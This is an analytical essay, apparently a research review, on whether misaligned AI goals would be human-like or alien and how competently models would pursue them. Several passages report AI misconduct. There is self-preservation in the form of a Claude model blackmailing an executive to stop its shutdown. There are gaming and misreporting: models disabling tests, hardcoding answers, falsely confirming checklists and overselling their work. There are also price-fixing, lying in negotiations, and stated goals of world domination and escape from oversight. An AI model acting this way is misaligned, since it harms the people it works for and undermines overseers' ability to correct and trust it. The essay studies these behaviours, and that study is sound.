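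They measured harmfulness by giving each model 320 provocative prompts, collecting ten answers to each and counting only the worst. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original models averaged 0.07, the trivia models 0.71 and the code models 0.39. They measured intentions by asking the models to choose between two options, such as avoiding harm or accepting it when it served the model's goals. On the questions about harm, where 1 means always choosing the harmful option, the original models scored 0, the trivia models 0.92 and the code models 0.19. The second round of training brought both misaligned groups below 0.1.

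The team also asked open questions, such as what goal a model would pursue if no one was controlling it. The trivia models' answers included world domination, personal power, chaos, self-preservation and collecting all data. One code model's stated goal was to steal the world's private data and exploit it for money. Another's was to be free of human oversight so that it could reprogram itself and other AIs. Almost all of these goals would suit a human villain or an AI in a film.

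This is weaker evidence for human-shaped goals than it looks. The published answers are selected examples, and Vaugrante and colleagues stopped using open questions in their measurements because many replies were ambiguous or random. In their multiple-choice questions, both options always describe something a person might want, so a model with an alien goal had no way to express it. Open questions let a model express such a goal, but they also encourage it to tell a story about an AI that has escaped control, and those stories usually end with the AI taking over the world.

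The models might also describe themselves as bad because that fits their new character, without inspecting any goal they have. But across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between harmful stated intentions and harmful answers was 0.90, where 1 would mean the versions ranked in the same order on both. That gives some reason to take the self-descriptions seriously, though only as descriptions of how the models answer questions.

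### Why a human-shaped goal would bring skill with it

The experiments so far concern which goals a model acquires. The argument that it would pursue human-shaped goals well starts from the same training text, which is full of people gaining power, deceiving one another and organising. It includes political memoirs that describe how politicians outmanoeuvred rivals, court records that show how fraudsters hid losses, and management books that explain how to get large groups to do what you want.

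A model whose goal is to control a company can draw on thousands of accounts of boardroom fights. These describe what to go for first, who is likely to object and what usually wins them over, and they help the model judge its progress. A model whose goal is to make the number of open windows in Lisbon equal the number of unread letters in Oslo has to work most of this out for itself. The company plan might have no unfamiliar steps, and even one can make a long plan much more likely to fail.

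Any agent would have part of this advantage, because companies have shares and boards regardless of what an AI has read. That part matters just as much for safety, but it isn't evidence that AI models are more competent at pursuing human-like goals than alien ones.

Models have already pursued familiar goals by harmful means in simulations. In one described by Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise profits, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a Claude model found out that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It sent him a message threatening to tell people it named unless he cancelled the five o'clock shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, and some chose blackmail or corporate espionage when their goals required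 it.

These cases show that models can use lying, collusion and threats to serve an ordinary goal. However, the profit goal came from the prompt, and neither simulation included an alien goal for comparison. Blackmail also takes only a few steps, and the scenario gave Claude the secret it needed.

Human text may be a worse guide to gaining power than its volume suggests. Villains in fiction usually lose, often because they explain their plans too early. Real people who deceive others and are never caught seldom write about how they did it, so written accounts over-represent failed schemes. A model could learn from those failures what to avoid, but a model playing a character might copy the character's mistakes.

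### The cartoon villain problem

Emergently misaligned models do seem to copy the mistakes. The models suggested stealing cargo from ships, invited Hitler's cabinet to a historical dinner party and wrote a story about going back in time to kill Einstein in his crib, according to Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors. Zvi, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, calls this "not strategic evilness" and thinks the models choose whatever sounds most evil at that moment.

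A model that wanted power and understood its situation would have good reason to seem harmless until it could act. But the models in Vaugrante and colleagues' study rated themselves as harmful when asked, and told the researchers that they wanted to dominate humanity. OpenAI's team needed only 120 examples of secure code to bring their insecure-code model's misalignment score down to 0%. A misaligned goal is not much of a threat if the model reveals it and 120 examples are enough to remove it.

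The experiments are much better evidence that human-shaped goals arise than that models pursue them well. But they are poor evidence that models pursue them badly, because they mostly consist of single questions, and the researchers never gave a misaligned model a computer, a budget and a month to attempt a takeover.

On the persona account, the characters were cartoonishly bad because the researchers trained on openly bad answers. By the same logic, training that rewarded quiet misconduct should select a quieter character, and human text has plenty of those. In the story about Linda and David, who want the same job, David writes Linda a lukewarm reference instead of threatening her, which leaves her chances slim. An Assistant modelled on David would be much harder to catch than one modelled on a Nazi. Developers would also notice and retrain openly bad characters sooner, so the misaligned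 characters that survive testing should tend to be discreet.

This reply is plausible, but supporting it would take an experiment in which quiet misconduct in training leads to quiet, competent misconduct elsewhere. *RL creates split personas* describes a result that counts against it. A model learned by reinforcement learning to exploit the programs that graded its work, but it appeared aligned wherever there was no obvious reward or grader, and it showed no sign of classic emergent misalignment. If training mainly selects characters, we might expect a habitual cheat to be dishonest in other ways too.

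A defender of the persona account could say that training had selected someone who cheats on exams but is otherwise decent, since there are many such people. That may be right, but an explanation this flexible could have fit either result. The account makes firmer predictions when the training examples clearly point to one kind of person, as malicious code does.

### Could a persona seek power for a reason?

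Marks defended the idea of a more dangerous persona on the forum LessWrong before he and his co-authors published their model. The discussion began when 1a3orn, in *1a3orn's shortform*, shared a letter in which Claude Opus objected to training that would make it dismiss animal welfare. In the comments, a sceptic argued that misaligned personas are an unlikely source of catastrophe. He worried about systems that undermine their supervisors because doing so helps them achieve almost any goal (Bostrom's instrumental convergence). He thought a system that did so because it was playing a racist supervillain would probably fail.

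Marks agreed that the broad misalignment in Betley's experiments was not the main danger, because developers should be able to detect or prevent it. He asked instead about a misaligned persona that seeks power or evades oversight to achieve a goal. Such a persona would have the motive the sceptic feared. Developers would also have extra options, such as training the model to act like a nice person or changing which characters appear in its pre-training text.

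The sceptic replied that the distinction mattered a great deal, because playing a character limits what a model can do. The persona's ways of thinking come from human text and haven't been optimised for gaining power, so its abilities should stop at roughly human level. In emergent misalignment, bad traits arrive together. He took this as a sign that the models weren't trying very hard to achieve anything bad, because a model that was trying hard would pretend to be perfectly aligned.

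Marks took this seriously but didn't think it was decisive. Current assistants already have abilities that no character in their pre-training text had, such as knowing the exact format for calling a software tool. The model seems to treat this as something the Assistant knows, while the Assistant otherwise remains the same sort of character. If so, developers could keep adding skills that go beyond human text without changing the character's human-like goals.

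I find Marks's reply more convincing on the narrow point about a ceiling. An ambitious person who learns to code or speak Mandarin is still the same ambitious person. A human-level ceiling wouldn't be very reassuring anyway, because humans have overthrown governments, and developers can run many copies of a model at once. The sceptic has a stronger case about effort. Someone acting out ambition may stop when the scene seems complete, and nobody has shown that a misaligned persona would keep working towards its goal for weeks without reminders in the conversation.

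The sceptic also argued that personas were already losing their influence. The exact wording of a prompt affects the answer much less than it used to, which he attributed to reinforcement learning. Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that a person would also answer a badly worded question sensibly, so reinforcement learning might have strengthened the human-like personas at the expense of everything else a text predictor does.

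The sceptic offered to bet on the outcome, but Marks preferred to wait until he had published a more precise version of his view. When he and his colleagues published it, they wrote that the persona model had not become a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, even though developers greatly expanded post-training that year. They based this on their impression of the models, not on a measurement, and they expect that much more post-training could still make assistants less like the characters in the training text.

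## The view that alien goals would be pursued too weakly to matter

The persona account also has a reassuring side, because it suggests that an alien goal might do little damage. The argument has five steps.

1. A language model's skill at pursuing goals comes from the people and characters it has learned to simulate.
2. None of them had the alien goal.
3. So the model has no practised way to plan for that goal, notice progress towards it or recover from setbacks.
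4. A misaligned goal does serious harm only if the model pursues it competently for a long time, despite people who try to stop it.
5. So an alien goal would do little serious harm, even if training produced one.

This view is an inference from the persona account and the poor scores on rare ciphers, and none of the studies below defends all of it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues come closest in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), where they write that AI agents currently pose less risk of deception and manipulation because they can't pursue goals steadily over long tasks. But they mean goals of every kind, and they add that agents without this weakness may be a greater threat.

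The third step depends on the extra assumption that skill at pursuing goals is tied to particular goals. People's skills mostly carry over from one goal to another. A wedding planner who has never organised a chess tournament still knows how to book a hall, keep to a budget and chase people who don't reply. The cipher tests suggest that language models' skills carried over less well in 2023, though a few worked examples closed most of GPT-4's gap in base-9 addition.

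The fourth step also has exceptions. An agent that already has access to a hospital's records could delete them in a minute, before its pursuit of the goal had time to weaken.

### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) reached a similar conclusion through a broader argument that doesn't mention alien goals. He pointed out that people who fear a paperclip maximiser assume it will be "supercoherent" as well as superintelligent, so that everything it does serves one goal. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they contradict themselves, undermine their own plans and change their minds about what they want. He suggested that a very intelligent AI might be incoherent too.

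His evidence was a small survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Others then ranked the whole list by either intelligence or coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. The more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it.

The survey records the opinions of 11 raters. Low coherence in this sense also doesn't imply low power. In an online discussion of later work on the theory, one commenter agreed that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but added that it is far more capable. According to *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein considered industrial accidents and misinformation more likely harms than a single misaligned AI taking control, but he also found it worryingly plausible that people could lose control of many hot messes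 at once.

### How consistent are a model's mistakes?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to replace these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team. They gave models the same task many times and split the errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when a model always picks the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes between attempts. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

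Incoherence = Variance / Error

For example, suppose a model tries 30 times to fix a bug, and one test scores each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The error is the average squared distance between the scores and 1. The squared bias is the squared distance between the average score and 1, and the variance measures how widely the scores spread around their average.

| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
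|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

With one pass-or-fail test, incoherence always equals the share of attempts that pass, so the model in the bottom row has the highest incoherence even though it is by far the most reliable of the three. Across many tests, incoherence matches the pass rate less closely, because a model may fail some tests every time and others only occasionally.

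Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. They collected about 30 attempts at each question.

On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, the team split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were clearly more incoherent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than that of natural differences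 in length.

On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were slightly less consistent, but that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers think this means the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to carry out a long series of steps reliably. If training a language model works the same way, a model could have a definite goal well before it could pursue that goal reliably.

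"The Hot Mess of AI" argues that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their own summary, the researchers give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. One reason is that a language model produces text step by step, and very few systems that work this way move towards a fixed goal, so making one do so takes a lot of training. Another is that small random errors add up over a long task unless something corrects them, and an agent often can't undo what it has done.

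When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. They think averaging would rarely work for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't go back and try again. But an agent could draft a plan 30 times and compare the drafts before doing anything irreversible.

The team's prediction leaves out an important case, in which developers reward the wrong thing. They think the tasks they tested had well-chosen scoring rules. When the rules are badly chosen, they worry that bias will come to dominate as models improve, because a capable model will learn the wrong objective accurately. So they recommend more work on *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted.

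### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, RobertM objects that incoherence as the paper measures it has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever makes a mistake, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all its error is variance. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. He also thinks that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments, so the paper's summary gives too much weight to the exceptions.

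RobertM also rejects the argument that few step-by-step systems head towards a goal. Few such systems write grammatical English either, but language models do, because developers train them to. Companies are working hard to train models that can complete long, difficult tasks.

One of the paper's team agreed in the comments that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. They said something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a better name for what they measured, and that they hadn't studied whether a model's errors are consistent within a single attempt. The later copy of their summary uses "error incoherence".

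A model that is incoherent in this sense may still pursue its goals strongly. It could pick a different harmful goal each time it runs and pursue that goal relentlessly until the run ends. Its errors would vary greatly between runs, so it would count as highly incoherent, but each run could be a disaster.

A commenter who defended the paper thought a model like this would be unstable, because a model that loses track of its goal between runs would probably lose track of it within a run too. He argued that a very capable model with a settled wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, so inconsistent failures are some evidence that a model doesn't have one. RobertM answered that a model hiding its goal would look friendly, though inconsistent, for as long as anyone was measuring it. Both are right, because inconsistent failures are evidence against a wrong goal that the model pursues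 openly but little evidence about whether it is hiding one.

The finding about longer reasoning is more robust, though its cause is unclear. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. If so, the extra variation would come from the questions and would not be evidence about the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests instead that instructions lose influence as a task goes on. It proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the model decides, to see whether the mistake disappears. If it does, the model has the skill and only needs a reminder.

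None of these experiments compared an alien goal with a human-typical one. If longer tasks make models erratic, that should weaken their pursuit of revenge or profit as well as of something bizarre. The hot mess theory therefore offers some reassurance about all misaligned goals, but no reason to think alien ones are safer.

### What weak pursuit looks like

A model could pursue a goal weakly by acting at random, doing nothing, or drifting into some other goal, and the last of these can do a lot of damage.

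In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to keep a quantity near a target, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. At each step the model chose how much to add, and then a random change pushed the quantity up or down. The model gained points for what it added and lost points when the quantity strayed too far from the target. The simulation reported these gains and losses after every step. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps.

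Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two, they often did well at first, then pushed one far beyond its target while keeping the other near its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15, 20 and 25 units in three consecutive steps starting at step 31, and by step 99 it was adding 325. That quantity ended 10,978 units above its target of 100, while the other ended three units above. Adding 325 units earned the model 325 points, but the penalty for being so far over the target was more than 100,000 points. In another run, it kept both quantities under control for about 40 steps, then let one climb to 227 above the target.

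Pihlakas and Kuriakose emphasise that these failures follow patterns and are not just noise. One explanation they offer is that the models copy their own recent actions, so after a few increases in a row they tend to choose another, regardless of the instructions. They also suggest that models may fall back on maximising when they are unsure what to do.

The evidence is thin because the two models are small and old, some runs went well from start to finish, and the paper gives no overall failure rates. Keeping something steady also isn't an alien goal, since people do it with their blood sugar and bank balances. But the runs show that an agent can be bad at the goal it was given and still have an enormous effect on the world. If the quantity had been a drug dose, GPT-4o mini's failure to pursue its goal would not have protected the patient.

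Doing nothing is a milder failure, and *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, found that it was common. The agents managed a simulated investment fund and had to either maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. No stock served both goals well. In some runs, the agents pursued profit for up to 64 steps as a means to the emissions goal, and then had to return to cutting emissions.

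The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, separately for buying the wrong stocks and for failing to sell them. Failing to sell was usually the bigger problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever bought the wrong stocks after the switch, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of its old stocks it kept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but it scored 0.72 for failing to sell them in the hardest version, which combined 64 steps of pursuing profit with messages urging it to continue.

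Agents also drifted towards a competing goal when emails and news articles put pressure on them, but they didn't simply drift towards the more familiar one. Text about fund managers surely contains more profit-seeking than emission-cutting, yet with ordinary instructions, agents told to maximise profits drifted more (scores of 0.51 to 0.93) than agents told to cut emissions (0.25 to 0.37). The messages were different in the two cases, which may explain some of the gap. Messages worked best when they appealed to the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that developers train into models, for example by saying that a change of strategy would help pension funds. So an agent with an alien goal might drift back towards being a helpful assistant, which would be a much better outcome than maximising some quantity without limit.

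### Familiar means to an alien end

The main objection to the weak-pursuit argument is that most of the steps toward an alien goal may be ordinary, as they would be for Bostrom's AI that counts sand. An AI trying to match Lisbon's open windows to Oslo's unread letters would first need money, access to many buildings and people willing to help. If it stole the money or blackmailed the people, it would do harm long before it started matching windows to letters.

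Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan has nine familiar steps and then one alien step. The AI succeeds at each familiar step 98% of the time and at the alien step 10% of the time. It achieves its goal in only about 8% of attempts, but it completes all nine familiar steps in about 83%. If people fear the theft and blackmail in the familiar steps more than the open windows at the end, they should care about the 83%.

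The runs in which agents switched from profit back to emissions are the nearest thing to a test of this objection. Cutting emissions isn't an alien goal, but the runs have the right structure because one goal serves as a means to another. The weakness appeared when agents had to turn from the means to the end, as the objection predicts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. The runs provide little evidence of how well the agents handled the first phase, because Arike and colleagues reran it whenever an agent finished with less than 95% of its money in profitable stocks.

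They designed these runs to look for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an AI adopts a means, such as money or power, as a permanent goal. Intrinsification would undermine the hope that an AI with alien goals would pursue them too weakly to matter. An AI that spent a year gathering money for its windows might lose interest in the windows and keep gathering money. It would then have no reason to stop, and it would be pursuing a human-typical goal with a year of practice.

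Agents can drift towards pursuing the means to a goal even when those means are unfamiliar. Menon and colleagues reversed the order, so that agents cut emissions first and then had to return to pursuing profit. Most newer models recognised when to switch and did fairly well afterwards, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still drifted noticeably. It seems that agents tend to continue whatever they have been doing, which for most alien goals would be gathering resources.

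### Holding on to an odd goal

A defender of the weak-pursuit argument can reply that keeping track of an odd goal throughout a long plan is also a skill, and that the familiar steps depend on it. The goal determines how much money is enough, which buildings to get into, and when an offer of help would divert the AI from it. An AI that loses track of the windows early on might never start the thefts.

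An agent also gets more reminders of familiar goals. Colleagues, customers and bank statements constantly remind a profit-seeker of profit, but nobody would ask an agent about a strange goal involving windows. If an agent had a 1% chance of losing its goal each day and nothing restored it, the goal would survive 100 days only about 37% of the time. Reminders would therefore make an agent better at pursuing familiar goals over time, even if both goals were equally difficult on any given day.

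The drift studies suggest that this weakness may be easy to fix, however. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents generally drifted much less, so length alone was not the main cause. When they erased the agents' history but left their investments in place, a longer profit-seeking phase no longer led to more drift. It seems the agents drifted largely because they were continuing their own past behaviour. An agent that periodically started afresh, with its goal restated at the start of its context, could avoid much of this drift.

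Clear instructions helped too. Telling agents that they had one and only one goal reduced drift under pressure in all four models.

Newer models have improved, but unevenly. When Menon and colleagues repeated the pressure test, every model except GPT-4o mini stuck to its goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when it reasoned before acting, usually worked out the goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 steps on a different goal, only GPT-5.1 fully recovered every time. Most of the others bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

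All these goals were given in prompts. A goal learned in training would remain even if the agent's history were erased. Otherwise, past behaviour would influence the agent in the same way, and none of these studies tested whether the trained goal would have a stronger effect.

An agent working openly can avoid forgetting its goal by writing it in a file and rereading it regularly. If the agent were hiding an alien goal from its developers, a monitor could find that file, so the agent would have to risk either forgetting the goal or being discovered.

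## The view that reward training builds the goal and the skill together

On both of the previous views, a model's skill at pursuing goals comes from human text. Reinforcement learning can also build skill, and it needs no human precedent. If a model acquires a goal because pursuing it earned high scores, the same training gave it practice at pursuing that goal. The competence asymmetry would then not protect against goals acquired this way, however alien they were.

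### How training filters out goals the model pursues badly

Reinforcement learning responds only to what a model does. A goal that never affects the model's actions can't affect its scores, so training can't strengthen it. If the model pursues a goal so clumsily that its scores fall, training will weaken that goal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program marks a model's attempts at a task as pass or fail. In 90% of attempts the model tries to do the task properly, and 20% of these pass. In the other 10% it only tries to get the program to record a pass. Each round of training then changes how common the two approaches are:

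New frequency ∝ old frequency × pass rate

The table shows how common pass-seeking becomes, depending on how good the model is at it to begin with.

| Rounds of training | If pass-seeking works 5% of the time | If pass-seeking works 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 75% |

This calculation uses Bayes' rule as in the persona account, but with the pass rate in place of the probability that a given character would give the answer. In real training the pass rates would change too, because each success makes the steps that led to it more likely. A model that ended up mostly seeking passes would therefore have had a lot of practice at getting them.

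If the model is clumsy at pursuing a goal to begin with, though, the goal disappears before practice can help. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related point in a comment on *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on a task it never completes, so the first successes have to come from pre-training. Human text may therefore influence which goals a model begins to pursue, even if it doesn't limit how well the model pursues them later.

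Reward training also gives a model practice only at what it scores. The maze network that learned to head for the top-right corner became good at getting there, but it learned nothing about stopping people from switching it off. Some goals also come from training without any practice at pursuing them. GPT-4.1 began to talk about world domination after researchers trained it on wrong trivia answers, but it had never practiced any step towards that goal.

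### Strange drives behind helpful behaviour

In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives models odd, complicated drives that usually happen to coincide with being helpful. They compare this to human evolution. Our ancestors' drives spread their genes effectively, but people with the same drives later invented contraception, and birth rates fell.

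A kind model and a strange one would both be helpful in ordinary conversations, so Yudkowsky and Soares look at unusual conversations. ChatGPT will explain that encouraging a vulnerable person's delusions is harmful, yet it has encouraged them in long conversations. They suggest that it may have trouble using this knowledge six hours into a conversation, or that it may be pursuing something else, such as an upbeat rhythm in the user's replies. That would be a thoroughly alien goal, and nobody has written a manual on how to achieve it, but a model could learn how from a great many scored conversations.

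Yudkowsky and Soares give mixed examples. GPT-5 sometimes wrote terrible prose that other language models admired, which is what we might expect if AI graders had scored its writing. But the list also includes blackmail, threats and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", all of which have plenty of human precedent. The examples are good evidence that developers often fail to get the behaviour they want, but weaker evidence that the resulting drives are alien. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can only speculate about what the drives are. Carlsmith grants that models' motives may well be alien but disputes how much that matters for safety.

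Supporters of this view have a stronger case when they warn against assuming that a model wants what its character says it wants. A model that plays a sea captain doesn't become one, and many different drives could make a model play a friendly assistant. The persona account also has to explain why a model that can play many characters would have the goals of the one it is playing.

Soares has a separate argument that pursuit won't stay weak. He thinks an AI that can complete long, difficult tasks must act as though it wants something, because it will keep meeting obstacles. If it gave up after each setback, it wouldn't reliably finish anything, so it has to keep finding new routes to the same target. He says this describes only the agent's behavior, and it needn't feel any desire. In this sense, we might reasonably say a blender wanted to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the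 pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

If Soares is right, the weak-pursuit argument will eventually stop applying. Developers are trying to build agents that can work for weeks, and an agent that forgets its goal after a day can't do that. But he also claims that the agent's real target needn't be the one its developers trained it towards, and he admits that he offers even less argument for this. An agent could instead learn a general skill of persisting with whatever task its user gives it, as a good contractor does. That would still undermine the weak-pursuit argument, because an agent that somehow acquired an alien goal could apply the same persistence to it.

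### What game-playing networks prove

Reward alone can produce skill. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that started with a random network and the rules of a game, and learned by playing against itself without studying human games. Before each move it searched ahead, using the network to estimate which moves were promising and who was likely to win. Training then adjusted the network's estimates to better match the search results and the final outcome of the game. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go.

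Marks and colleagues concede that any agency in networks like AlphaZero can't have come from a persona, because these networks never learned one. Humans also try to win at chess, but this made no difference to AlphaZero, which would have learned a similar game that no human had ever played in the same way. So neural networks aren't inherently worse at goals without human precedent. If language models are worse at them, it is because their training starts with human text.

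But board games suit this kind of training unusually well. A computer can easily play millions of games, the rules never change, and the winner is always clear. The network can also play an equally strong copy of itself, which gives it useful feedback at every level because it can expect to win about as often as it loses. A goal like matching Lisbon's open windows to Oslo's unread letters has none of these advantages. According to the persona account, training can also reuse a language model's existing ability to simulate people.

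Marks and colleagues are unsure whether training will keep favouring this reuse as post-training grows. They suggest it might stop favouring personas when no human-like character could easily do the work, such as interpreting industrial sensor readings or directly running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. But each generation of models learns from text about the previous ones, so a future model might have a detailed idea of an AI assistant that runs factories, and play that character.

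*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona model as roughly true, but points out that no superintelligent AI appears in the training data. A model that reinforcement learning made superintelligent would have to extrapolate its character's behavior from the assistants in that data, and the result might not be what people would want on reflection.

### A simple mechanism that chooses among personas

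A model could also pursue a goal that none of its personas has. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which persona the model plays, and its choices could serve that goal. Marks and colleagues call this the *router* view.

One example is a model that developers train to keep users engaged. The mechanism could learn to search through the available personas for one that the user finds engaging. None of the personas would have to care about engagement. One might be a gossip, another a sympathetic listener and another someone who loves an argument.

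A mechanism that tries several personas could work surprisingly well. If each persona has a 20% chance of holding a particular user's interest, independently of the others, then trying five would turn up one that works about 67% of the time.

Marks and colleagues show how the same arrangement could deceive people without a dishonest persona. In their example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, who would honestly say he didn't know, whenever the Olympics come up.

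On the router view, the goal and the skill come from different places, which is a problem for both earlier views. Reward would supply the goal, which could be quite unlike anything in human text, while the personas would supply well-practised human skills. The damage would be limited, though, if the mechanism were as simple as Marks and colleagues imagine. They expect its goal to be predictable from the training and think the mechanism might stop working in situations very different from those it was trained in. Because it could only choose between personas, it couldn't plan a robbery, for example, without choosing a persona who would.

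They don't report finding such a mechanism, but they describe one result that is hard to explain if models only have preferences while playing the Assistant. They wrote a message from a user who was about to flip a coin to decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 liked and one that it strongly disliked. When the model continued the user's message, it made the coin favour the task it liked 88% of the time and the other task 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the same model before post-training usually gave each side of the coin a probability of around 50%. The model might have acquired preferences of its own, but the Assistant's traits might also have carried over to the other characters it plays.

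### Training models to look successful

Developers may already be training models to pursue an unintended goal skilfully. *Reward-seeking* means pursuing a high score, or the appearance of success, instead of what the score was meant to measure. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described something close to it in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often for long, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check.

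In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could be interrupted partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model played down how much was missing by saying it had kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the restructuring, it said it hadn't.

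He tried requiring models to complete a checklist before stopping, and then to type a sentence confirming that they had. Sometimes they typed the sentence without completing the checklist, or cited time limits that didn't exist. He writes that he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest", though he warns that traits which go together in people may not do so in AIs.

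Greenblatt calls the behaviour *apparent-success-seeking*. He thinks most of it comes from a jumble of motives and habits that each scored well in training. He doesn't think the models have a coherent misaligned goal or are deliberately sabotaging his work. He mainly blames the way developers score tasks that are hard to check. If a grader rarely notices a missing section but does notice a failed one, a model can score higher by skipping the difficult part without mentioning it.

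The skill seems to be growing too. The models' reports sometimes persuaded AI reviewers that the work was good, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. His impression is that models are getting better at seeming useful faster than at being useful, especially on work that is hard to check. We would expect this if training were building the motive and the skill together.

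This is only an impression, however, and Greenblatt notes that he uses the models in unusual ways. He also often found it hard to tell dishonesty from incompetence. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but he expected it to persist on work that even experts have trouble judging.

He also describes how the jumble could become more dangerous if developers start training on real work, partly to fix these problems. A model might then learn that cheating counts against it only if someone discovers it, even months later. That would give it a reason to plan further ahead and to interfere with the people or systems that might expose it, and it would get practice at both.

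### Reflexes or a goal?

Nostalgebraist thinks the behaviour Greenblatt describes is more like a set of reflexes that reward has instilled than the flexible pursuit of reward as a goal. A model that flexibly pursued approval would stop overselling its work once it learned that Greenblatt hated this. Users can easily get Claude to agree that they dislike the overselling, but it keeps doing it.

Researchers can distinguish a trained reflex from the goal of getting a high score by changing what the grader rewards. Suppose training has taught a model to end every report with a cheerful list of achievements, and the model then finds out that the grader deducts points for such lists. A model acting on reflex would still include the list, but one seeking a high score would leave it out. Competence at the goal matters much more for the score-seeking model, because it could adapt to circumstances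 that its training never covered.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. A co-author argued in the comments on nostalgebraist's essay that models do adapt this way, and that regular cheating in everyday coding fits the same pattern. Nostalgebraist replied that he already agreed about the adaptation. He claimed that it depends on the situation, and that models behave differently when they seem to be in a graded exercise than when they are helping him with ordinary work. He hardly ever saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheat in his own use.

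Another commenter thought the important difference was supervision. When he checked a model's work often, he was usually happy with the results. But when he told a model to keep working until a few hundred tests passed and came back hours later, he would find that it had declared 15 of them impossible and disabled them, and had written the expected answers to ten others directly into the program. Both explanations could be right, because long, unsupervised runs resemble automatically scored training more than a conversation does.

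The line between reflexes and a goal may not be sharp. As training becomes more varied, a reflex has to respond to more features of the situation to keep earning reward. A model with enough reflexes, each sensitive enough to the situation, could pursue a score about as well as a model with a single explicit goal, at least in situations that resemble training.

### The Hugging Face incident

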